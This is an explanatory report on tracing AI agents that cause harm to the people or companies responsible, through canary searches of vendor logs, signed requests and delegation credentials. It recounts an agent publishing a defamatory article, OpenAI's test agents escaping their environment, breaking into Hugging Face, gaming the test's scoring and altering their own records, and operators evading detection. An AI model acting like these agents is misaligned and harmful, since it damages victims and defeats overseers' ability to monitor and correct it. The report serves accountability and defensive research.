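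The operator came forward voluntarily in mid-February, publishing an anonymous statement and the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to champion free speech, and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It also told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, and Shambaugh found it remarkable how ordinary it was.

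The operator said that when the agent reported complaints about its behaviour, they told it only that it "should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

Shambaugh's odds for the three explanations rest on evidence he set out on The Shamblog:

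| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without direction | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could; the article had invented facts and the style of AI text; the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout; their statement was anonymous and impossible to verify; they waited six days to come forward |
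| A person was posing as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have made such an attack before; many supposed agents on Moltbook may have been people |

The evidence for the first explanation is strongest on who wrote the words and weaker on whether anyone asked for them, because an agent following an order also writes quickly and makes things up. The apology and the lack of further attacks are more helpful on the second question, since someone who enjoyed provoking people would probably have continued.

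To support the third explanation, a human impostor, Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University study, evidently Li's, which he said estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people masquerading as bots. He noted that this might include people prompting real agents. But the figure is the share of frequently posting accounts whose timing was irregular, so it adds almost nothing to the case for an impostor. Shambaugh's odds are his own judgement, not a calculation, and although he is well informed, he was also the victim.

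His 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative instruction file, or the agent may have made the file more combative over time, since OpenClaw's default version invites agents to edit it. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote at least some of it. But the operator claimed not to know when two of the most aggressive lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", had appeared.

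Dated versions of the file and a log of the operator's messages might have settled most of this. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version and later deleted the machine. The model vendors' logs may still have contained parts of the exchange.

By their own account, the operator learned of the complaints from the agent and gave it new guidance. They then kept it running until six days after the article appeared. The agent became inactive on GitHub around the time Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down. Even if the agent wrote every word unprompted, the operator could have stopped it much sooner.

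### When people do the work of a supposed AI

A company may have the opposite reason to deceive, because investors pay more for software than for manual labour. In April 2025, US federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate's app promised to let customers buy from any online shop with one tap. According to the prosecutors, Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed these purchases without human help, except in rare cases.

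The prosecutors alleged in an indictment that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors, many of them in a call centre in the Philippines, were entering the orders by hand. They also alleged that the company tracked its automation rate internally and that Saniger restricted who could see it. A court still had to test these allegations.

A customer would have had trouble discovering this, since a parcel arrives the same way whether a person or a program ordered it. Internal records are much better evidence. An investigator who suspects hidden workers should compare the number of tasks the company says its AI completed with its payments to model vendors and to contractors. If a service reports a million automated purchases but pays for a large call centre and very few model calls, the investigator should ask it to explain the difference.

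In a case like this, the alleged wrong is the false claim of automation, and the person who made it is easy to name. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, but may well have told the truth about the agent's independence. The share of the work a machine did is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to find someone accountable.

### What the degree of direction changes

Suppose the woman receiving insults from "northgate_77" discovers who operates the account. The operator says that the agent acted alone. Four different records could help her check:

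| What may have happened | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| The operator typed the insults | The model vendor's logs contain no matching text |
| The operator told the agent to send them | An order in the chat history shortly before the first message |
| The operator's standing instructions encouraged them | A copy of the instruction file dated before the first message |
| The agent rewrote its own instructions | An edit history showing that the agent made the change |

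An operator who typed the insults was trying to hurt her. If the agent rewrote its own instructions, the operator may never have wanted to insult anyone, though they may have been careless in leaving it unattended. These differences in intent and fault could affect what a court orders the operator to do. But all four cases have an operator, so she can demand that the messages stop without knowing which case is true.

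She needs to act quickly to preserve the records, because the operator has most of them and may have a good reason to delete them.

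## Tracing an agent to the account and company that run it

An operator who wipes an agent's machine still cannot delete the model vendor's logs. But a victim usually doesn't know which vendor to ask, and the vendor doesn't know which of its sessions caused the harm.

Investigators can bridge this gap by manually comparing evidence from both sides until they find a match. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

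### How two companies found they were investigating the same break-in

OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report in August 2026:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents, which had got out of their test environment, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without naming a culprit |
| 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
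| 19 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | The two companies linked their investigations |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly named its own models |

By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI's staff did not know that their own agents were responsible, and they did not at first see a connection even after the alert on 19 July.

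The connection came from a fairly routine request to replace credentials. OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been keeping files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server.

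The hostname was the strongest of these clues, because only it pointed to OpenAI in particular. The matching credentials suggested that both companies were looking at the same theft, but stolen credentials can pass from one thief to another. The shared account had a similar weakness, because the agents had got into it with an already public credential that other people could also have used. A victim who finds a hostname that points to a particular company should contact that company straight away, even if it seems an unlikely attacker.

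Following the accounts alone could have led investigators to the agents' victims. The agents used the leaked credentials of several Hugging Face users, and OpenAI counted four more accounts, on four other services, that the agents accessed during the incident.

### Why the published timings differ

Press accounts disagree about when the attack began, mostly because they treat different events as its start. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates it from 9 July. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July but shows the agents inside the company's systems for only about two and a half days. That fits a break-in on 11 July after preparation elsewhere. *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*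 (Washington Examiner, 2026) places the two and a half days before the attack, which seems to be a misreading.

Sources also differ by a day on when the companies first made contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference and listed the contact under 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report.

OpenAI says it told Hugging Face about its role in the intrusion on 20 July, the same day it found the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI confirmed its role roughly ten days after the intrusion. The headline could suggest that OpenAI knew all along, but by its account it hadn't noticed sooner.

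*OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cited Reuters for the claim that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. But OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders linked it to the same type of test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A regulator deciding what OpenAI must answer for would probably care more about those warnings than about whether the attack began on 9 or 11 July.

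### What outsiders and the vendor's own records added

Outsiders have since linked other activity to OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Claims Journal, reports that in September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs of an earlier episode. The evidence indicated that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne said the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". OpenAI replied that its technical report had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went further than the report described.

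A separate incident affected RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. If that is true, outsiders can trace an agent to a company before the company knows its agent is responsible. But the group's researchers already had a suspect and knew how its agents behaved. Recognising an agent by its behaviour would be much less useful if thousands of customers used the same model.

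Once investigators know which company to ask, they can learn things from its records that the victim's records don't show. OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including their written reasoning. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could pass off improper answers as legitimate. OpenAI had originally thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions.

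Such records can be wrong or incomplete, and the agents had altered some records of their own actions. OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents, so outsiders cannot fully judge how far those instructions contributed to what happened.

### An investigation that began with the vendor

Anthropic's investigation of a 2025 espionage campaign went in the opposite direction, from the vendor to the victims. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September, according to its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers had used Claude Code to attack roughly thirty targets, as Chocron and colleagues note. Anthropic's staff investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts they identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

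Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publicly name anyone involved. It did ban the accounts, which cut off the attackers' access through them.

A vendor can connect attacks on organisations that have never spoken to each other, because the same accounts may be behind all of them. But it has to notice the attacks first, and vendors look for activity that appears dangerous. Two hundred insulting messages from "northgate_77" may look like a novelist's dialogue or an ordinary argument. The woman receiving them needs a way to direct the vendor to the session that produced them.

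### How a canary search works

The method that Chocron and colleagues propose would provide one. It involves an authorised party, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or a hosting company, which acts on the victim's behalf and has an established relationship with the vendors. The search has four steps:

1. The authorised party plants one or more markers, or canaries, in something the agent will read.
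2. It notes when the agent reads them.
3. It sends the markers to each participating vendor and asks for a search of a narrow window around that time.
4. The vendor searches its logs and produces a ranked shortlist of matching sessions, each linked to an account.

If the agent reads the marker at time τ, the window runs from τ − δ to τ + δ, where the margin δ allows for delays and differences between clocks. Suppose the platform's abuse team, with the woman's permission, sends "northgate_77" a reply containing a marker at 21:14. With a margin of two minutes, each vendor would search only the sessions active between 21:12 and 21:16.

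The vendor can then warn the account holder or suspend the account. It can also give the results to the authorised party for further investigation or a legal case. The search takes place on the vendor's systems, so the authorised party can't read other customers' conversations.

An agent that answers messages is easy to reach. If the agent instead chooses its own targets, the authorised party has to predict where it will go next, plant markers there, and set up an alert that records when something reads them. If the prediction is wrong, the agent usually never sees the markers and the search finds nothing, but the error doesn't by itself cause a false match.

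### Exact text and meaning

The simplest marker is a string of text unlikely to appear anywhere else at that moment. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a support message. If the six characters after the hyphen are random letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion (36⁶) possible codes, so another session is extremely unlikely to contain the same one by coincidence. A vendor can also search for the code very quickly.

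A long enough passage of ordinary text also works if it is unique within the window. This could be very useful to someone who has already answered an abusive agent. The woman's own replies and the times she sent them might be enough for a search, without anyone planting anything new, if the vendor kept its logs from that weekend.

In the tests, exact-text searches recovered every code planted in a conversation or cyber task when the agent's software passed the text on unchanged. But harmless processing can change the text before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may transcribe a code incorrectly, and software that summarises web pages may leave it out. Even when an AI model first extracted the content of web pages, the eight most durable kinds of visible marker each got through more than 60% of the time.

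Markers of meaning are designed to survive such changes. They are features of the content itself, such as a caller's mood, a topic or the purpose of a web page. A summary might drop a code but still show that the caller was anxious and kept bringing up a delayed parcel.

Many innocent conversations also involve anxious callers, so one feature cannot identify a session. The authorised party instead draws k features at random from a list of n and keeps the selection secret. The vendor must detect m of the k features to declare a match. The conversation tests used a list of 30 features, from which five can be drawn in 142,506 combinations. Requiring only three of the five allows the vendor's software to miss two and still find the session.

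To choose the features for a list, Chocron and colleagues checked how often each one occurred in 500 ordinary examples. They left out the rarest, which would look conspicuous, and the most common, which would hardly narrow the search.

### Recovery and false matches in the tests

The recovery rate is the share of marked items that the search finds. The false-match rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly flags. These were the main results for markers of meaning:

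| Type of content | Features required | Recovery rate | False-match rate | Unmarked items checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Cyber tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

An AI model generated the conversations, each with six user turns and six agent turns, covering everyday requests for help in 41 scenarios. Another AI step planted each feature by rewriting one of the user's turns without changing its topic. A small detection program then looked for the features in the model's internal activity. The large sample makes the 1.5% precise for conversations like these, but real harassment or fraud could give quite different results.

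For the web test, Chocron and colleagues planted features in pages sampled from 10,000 English-language documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They trained a text classifier to detect the features and checked it against other pages from the archive. The false-match rate was high. Requiring all five features cut it to 2.0% but also reduced the recovery rate to 86.3%.

The cyber test used a purpose-built agent that attempted fifteen hacking exercises on isolated servers. There were only 150 unmarked sessions, so one extra false match would raise the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The true rate for such sessions could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 8%.

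The marked examples in the web and cyber tests were also longer than the unmarked ones. Longer text gives the classifier more evidence, so part of the high recovery rate may come from length. Chance matches are also more likely in longer text, so the false-match rate could be higher among long, innocent sessions.

Operators who know about the method can sometimes evade it, and in one test evasion reduced recovery in conversations from 96.4% to 19.2%. Nobody in these tests searched a vendor's live logs or tried to identify a real operator.

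### Why most of the shortlist may be innocent

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low, but a vendor has to apply it to every session in the window. The expected number of false matches is:

false matches = number of innocent sessions × false-match rate

Suppose 10,000 sessions were active and only one belonged to the agent. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, about 150 other sessions would match. The search would probably find the agent's session too, but each match would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one.

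Chocron and colleagues also tested a stricter setting for conversations, which required six of nine features to match. It had a false-match rate of 0.20% and a recovery rate of 79.0%. Among 10,000 sessions, it would produce about 20 false matches and have a 21% chance of missing the agent. A matched session would still have only about a 4% chance of being the right one.

Repeating the search could help much more. If the second search's errors were independent of the first's, it would wrongly match 1.5% of the 150 remaining innocent sessions, or about two.

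| Search of 10,000 sessions | Expected false matches | Chance of finding the right session |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 1.5% | 150 | 96.4% |
| One stricter test at 0.20% | 20 | 79.0% |
| Two independent tests at 1.5% | About 2 | 92.9% |

The vendor ranks the matches, so the right session may well be near the top, but the published rates count every session that reaches the threshold, whatever its rank. A busy vendor could also have far more than 10,000 sessions in the window. With a million sessions, one test with a 1.5% false positive rate would give 15,000 false matches, and requiring a match on two such independent tests would give 225. Noting the time precisely narrows the window, which can matter as much as improving the classifier.

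### Why a second test may not be independent

Two tests are independent only if an innocent session that matched the first is no more likely than other innocent sessions to match the second. This is often untrue. A long, emotional conversation may contain many of the features on the list, so it could match one selection after another. A classifier that mistakes sarcasm for anger in the first test will probably do so again in the second.

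If 20% of the sessions that falsely matched the first test also matched the second, the 150 false matches would fall to 30, not two. If all of them also matched the second, all 150 would remain.

Features may also occur together within a single session. In the cyber test, an unmarked session triggered an average of 6.3 of the 28 feature detectors, or 22.5% of them. If each detector had that chance of being triggered, independently of the others, at least four out of five would be triggered in about 1% of unmarked sessions:

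5 × 0.225⁴ × 0.775 + 0.225⁵ ≈ 0.0105

The measured false-match rate was 3.6%. The small sample could explain some of the difference, but we would also expect a difference if certain features tend to appear together. Chocron and colleagues don't claim that features are independent in general, and they point out that you can't tell how often features appear together from how common each one is.

A second test is more convincing if it relies on a different kind of evidence. The vendor's logs include the model's output as well as its input, so the vendor could check whether a shortlisted session produced the insults the woman received. If the session contains several of her messages and several of the agent's answers, word for word and in order, a coincidence is very unlikely. An agent's software might reword the output before sending it, so the lack of an exact match would not rule out the account.

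### When the vendor's logs are not enough

The method cannot find an agent whose model runs on the operator's own machine, but it works for openly available models if the operator uses them through a hosting service that keeps logs.

Agents may also use several vendors, as MJ Rathbun did. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. A marker reaches only the vendor whose model reads it. The authorised party may not know which vendor that is and would then have to ask them all, and each search would add false matches. At the 1.5% rate, searching five vendors with 10,000 active sessions each would produce about 750 false matches.

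Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors keep their logs for a limited period. Searching for markers of meaning may also require a temporary store of the model's internal activity, which a vendor might delete sooner than the text. As soon as an incident comes to light, an investigator should ask vendors to preserve their records, before deciding what to search for. Even then, a vendor that has promised a customer not to keep any text may have nothing to search.

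The method also assumes that the vendor searches honestly and keeps the request secret from the operator. That is a large assumption if the vendor itself is responsible for the agent, as OpenAI was for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a search of only customer accounts could have missed them. Vendors that take part should search their internal tests as well.

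Even a correct match identifies only an account. The operator may have opened it in a false name, paid through someone else or stolen the real customer's credentials. The account may also belong to a business that builds the model into its own product, and that business then has to search its records for the user. Investigators can compare payment details, login records and contact information, but these may lead to another false name or to someone who knew nothing about the agent.

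### Protecting people from a wrong match

Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties and to keep a record that others can audit. Otherwise, a stalker could pose as a victim to unmask someone, or a company could use the system to find an anonymous critic. They also want the vendor's abuse team to review each match, or the match to go through a legal process, before anyone acts on it. They leave the threshold to vendors and authorised parties, who should consider how serious a mistake would be.

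A single threshold is probably not enough, because some responses do much more damage than others when the match is wrong. A reasonable scale would be:

| Response | Harm to an innocent customer | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the session's logs | Slight, if nobody else sees them | One match |
| Contact the account holder | Worry and inconvenience | A match and a human review of the session |
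| Suspend the account | Lost work or income | An exact-text match, or two different kinds of evidence, and a human review |
| Reveal the customer's name | Exposure, legal costs or retaliation | Everything required for suspension, and a valid legal order |

If an agent is in the middle of a dangerous attack, the vendor may have to suspend the account on weaker evidence. It should then review the decision quickly and restore the account if the match was wrong.

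The reviewer should also ask how the marker reached the session. An exact-text match shows that the session contained the marked text, but the session may not be the agent's. If the woman pasted the conversation into a chatbot to ask for advice, her own account would match. Another company's AI search tool might also produce a match by reading a marker on a public web page. The authorised party can reduce this risk by planting markers in private messages and asking the victim not to copy them.

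For markers of meaning, the vendor can repeat the search with selections of features that nobody planted. When Chocron and colleagues tested marked conversations against the wrong selection, requiring five of nine features to match, 1.9% still matched. A session that matches many unplanted selections as well as the real one probably just contains a lot of common features, which would be a good reason to take it off the shortlist.

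A correct match can still mislead investigators about who is to blame. Someone may have stolen the account, or text on a web page may have redirected a harmless agent. In the second case, Chocron and colleagues would still treat the account as responsible for the session, while recognising that an outside attacker was the immediate cause. The account holder should therefore have a chance to explain before the vendor takes any lasting action, unless a warning would endanger someone or lead to evidence being destroyed.

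The method spares operators from having to register in advance or give their agents identifiers that everyone can see. Most operators would never notice a search, although the vendor would briefly scan their sessions. But investigators can start only after something has gone wrong, and they may have to ask several companies before they find the right account.

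## Identifiers that agents carry and show

Investigators could skip much of this searching if agents carried identifiers. An agent identifier is a checkable label or credential that shows which agent is acting and, in some designs, for whom. If "northgate_77" had shown one, the woman might have known which company to contact when the first insult arrived, without anyone having to plant a canary.

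Few agents carry identifiers. Most agents in the AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues do not even disclose by default that they are AI.

### What an identifier can prove

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that a unique identifier could link an action to an agent and to its user, developers and deployer. Most identifiers establish only part of this. Suppose an agent tries to book a room on a hotel's website:

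| What the hotel wants to know | What could show it | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor an agent? | A user-agent string, the text in which a program names itself to a website | Whether the text is true, since anyone can copy or omit it |
| Which software is it? | A credential from the software's developer | Which of its many users is running it |
| Who operates it? | A signature made with the operator's key | Whether the operator's name belongs to a real person or company |
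| Who authorised this booking? | A signed statement from the customer | Whether the agent did what the customer meant |
| Within what limits? | A price cap and an expiry date in that statement | Whether the agent has already spent the money elsewhere |

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that people working on internet standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. The difference matters for tracing because a label reading "OpenClaw" on MJ Rathbun's requests would have been accurate, but it would also have fitted every other agent running that program.

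Flanagan also separates identity from permission. A site that knows which software is asking still knows very little about whether to allow the request. A site can also confirm that an agent has permission without learning who granted it.

### One signed request, step by step

An operator can make a label much harder to fake by adding a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites, usually known as Web Bot Auth. Suppose a company called Alder Travel runs an agent that checks hotel prices:

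1. Alder creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
2. When the agent wants a page, its software chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the hotel site's name and the time the signature expires.
3. The software combines these parts into a message, m, and uses the private key to calculate a signature for it.
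4. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of the signed parts, and a "Signature-Agent" header that tells the hotel's site where to find Alder's directory.
5. The site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches m.
6. If it does, and the signature hasn't expired, the site decides whether to let the agent in.

In symbols, steps 3 and 5 are:

signature = Sign(private key, m)

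Verify(public key, m, signature) = valid or invalid

If someone changes the expiry time from 10:01 to 11:01, m changes and the check fails. Someone who copies the whole request cannot use it on another hotel's site, because m contains the first hotel's name. They could send it to the same hotel again until 10:01, unless the site rejects repeats.

A valid signature shows that the sender had the private key that matches the public key on Alder's website. It doesn't show that Alder is a real company, because a fraudster can register a website under a false name. The signature also protects only the parts of the request on the list. If the list leaves out the text of a message, the signature doesn't prove what the message said. A site that may need the evidence later should save the whole request and the public key, because the operator can remove an old key from the directory.

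OpenAI signs every web request that its ChatGPT agent sends. A victim would know from the signature to ask OpenAI, but not which customer set the task. If OpenAI logged its signatures, it could look up the request by its signature instead of searching thousands of sessions for matching text. A missing signature doesn't rule out a company, since the company may also run agents that don't sign their requests.

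### From a person to an agent to a second agent

Showing who authorised an agent's action requires a chain of credentials. Suppose Maria asks Alder's agent to book a hotel room by Friday for no more than €600, and it passes the job to a booking company's agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) would extend the login systems that websites already use, in which an identity provider, such as the company behind a "log in with" button, confirms who a user is. In Maria's case, the chain might have two credentials:

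| | Credential A | Credential B |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | Maria's identity provider, with her consent | Alder's agent |
| Who may use it | Alder's agent | The booking company's agent |
| Most it can spend | €600 | €450 |
| Expires | Friday | Wednesday |

The second agent finds a room for €430 and sends the hotel both credentials. The hotel checks that a provider it trusts signed A, that the agent named in A signed B, and that B's limits are within A's. If B allowed €800, the hotel should refuse the booking, because Alder's agent cannot pass on more authority than it received.

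*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) sets out the same rule, that each step should only narrow the authority. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. According to the draft, most existing access tokens carry a fixed set of permissions. Often only the issuing company's own policy prevents a later agent from exceeding an earlier one's authority, and an outsider cannot check this from the token. The hotel may also have no agreement with Maria's identity provider and no particular reason to trust it.

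Even a perfect chain can allow overspending. If the second agent used B to pay €430 to one hotel and €300 to another, each payment would be below €450, but the total of €730 would exceed Maria's limit. Neither hotel could see the other's booking, so a bank or the identity provider would have to keep a running total. A malicious web page might also trick the agent into booking the wrong hotel while every signature remained valid. Still, the credentials would help Maria prove what she had allowed and show an investigator which agent received which powers.

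### Who vouches for the name

A signature is only as informative as the name attached to the key, and the main designs rely on different people to get that name right.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. It compares them to aircraft identifiers, which can pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about all 747s. The paper also explores how deployers could implement identifiers for AI systems.

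*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only inside one organisation's systems, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. An identity provider can match an agent's global identifier to its local one and confirm that the agent exists.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone add an agent to a public registry. Each entry is a token that its owner can transfer, and it links to a file describing the agent.

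| Design | Who vouches for the name | What happens if the name is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chan's instance identifiers | The deployer | The victim has to rely on the records of the company they are complaining about |
| Authenticated delegation | The identity provider | Every site that trusts the provider may accept the agent, but investigators can ask the provider who signed up |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator, through its own website | A thief with the private key can pose as the operator until sites stop accepting that key |
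| ERC-8004 | Nobody; the ledger shows only which address owns the entry | Investigators have to trace the address, as they do with DAO voters |

The owner of an ERC-8004 entry can also transfer it. An operator could build up a good reputation for an agent and sell the entry to a fraudster, so investigators would need to check who owned it when the agent acted. The public ledger makes this fairly easy, though it again identifies the owner only by an address.

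*AICID* (2026) comes closest to naming a person openly. It proposes identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, with a public record listing the underlying model, the agent's publications and a linked human operator. This suits science, where authors normally want credit. But a journal should contact the named operator, because a name in the record doesn't prove that the person agreed to be listed.

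### Where the standards stand

In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre is studying how to apply established identification and authorisation methods to agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so this work won't by itself oblige operators to identify their agents.

Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 included "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, each agent has a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that cover specific tasks, expire, and can't be passed on by the agent. Cloud companies would tie credentials to the machines the agents run on, so that a stolen credential would not work elsewhere. Many agents exist only briefly, because another agent creates them for one task and then deletes them.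 Giving each of these agents a permanent credential is impractical, but if they have temporary ones, someone needs to keep a record of each credential after its agent is deleted.

Web Bot Auth is further along than most of the delegation work. An IETF working group adopted Meunier and Major's proposal on 1 September 2026, though it is still a draft. Meunier and Major work for Cloudflare and Google, and Cloudflare already uses parts of the same technology to verify signed agents for the websites it serves.

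Standards for tracing a whole chain of agents are at an earlier stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind asked the IETF in May 2026 for a session on auditing agents that act for users across several services. The IETF declined in July, but Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place at IETF 127, its November meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, where people discuss whether the IETF should take on a new subject. A related draft, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let investigators reconstruct everything from the user's original intention to the agent's final action. That would be much more useful than a name alone, but every company in the chain would have to keep compatible records.

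It is unclear how many agents sign their requests. There seems to be no independent measurement of signed traffic, and the companies that publish figures often sell bot-filtering services. OpenAI and Cloudflare already use signed requests, but no signed request is known to have led an investigator to someone who was then held responsible. Their use for finding accountable people is therefore only a proposal.

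### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting since 2025 over whether Perplexity's shopping assistant properly identifies itself. The assistant is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can shop for its user. In a complaint quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant's activity as that of Google Chrome, an ordinary browser.

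According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon set up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet assistant on 19 August 2025 and alleged that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the assistant's user-agent string. Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and accept a site's decision to admit or refuse them.

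Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a federal law against computer hacking and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold and cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent instructions back, but did not communicate directly with Amazon's.

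Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. It argued that the ruling made it harder for website owners to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", MLex (2026) reported. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

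On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon now relies on contract law, which Smith had left open by noting that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Smith did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does, or whether agents have a general duty to identify themselves.

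Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the day before. Constantin reports that Amazon objected partly because Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service.

The agents in these disputes shop through customers' accounts, so Amazon can already see whose account an order came from, and an identifier would not reveal anyone new. Amazon wants to know which software is shopping, which would let it block that software. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Digital Watch says critics fear such rules could protect Amazon from competition.

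Agents that identify themselves may be easier to block. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (November 2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the label ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information from websites. An operator who saw this could reasonably conclude that identifying its agents would hurt its business.

### Protecting lawful users and anonymous speakers

Identifiers may also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's requests could reveal much more than a list of visited websites would. If the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, an airline, a clinic and a recruiter could match their records and work out what the person is doing.

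*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. This could be especially dangerous for people who use an agent to criticise a government or report wrongdoing. Chan thinks that identifiers are most justified when an agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people. But the second category includes both "northgate_77" insulting a stranger and a whistleblower's agent writing to a journalist.

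One answer is to hold the name in escrow. An identity provider would check who the person was, keep the name secret, and reveal it only after a court order or similar legal process. To stop websites from matching their records, the provider could give each site a different label for the same person:

label = H(secret, person, site)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Maria's label at the airline would look unrelated to her label at the clinic, but the provider could use its secret to link both to her. The woman receiving insults could report the label on the messages. The provider could then immediately warn the operator or withdraw the credential, and a judge could decide later whether she was entitled to the operator's name.

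Escrow gives the provider a lot of power. The provider may learn which sites everyone's agents visit, and a hacker who got into its records could expose all its customers at once. To reduce both risks, two organisations in different countries could each hold part of the information needed to reveal a name. Even with the labels, sites can still match people by a delivery address or a payment card.

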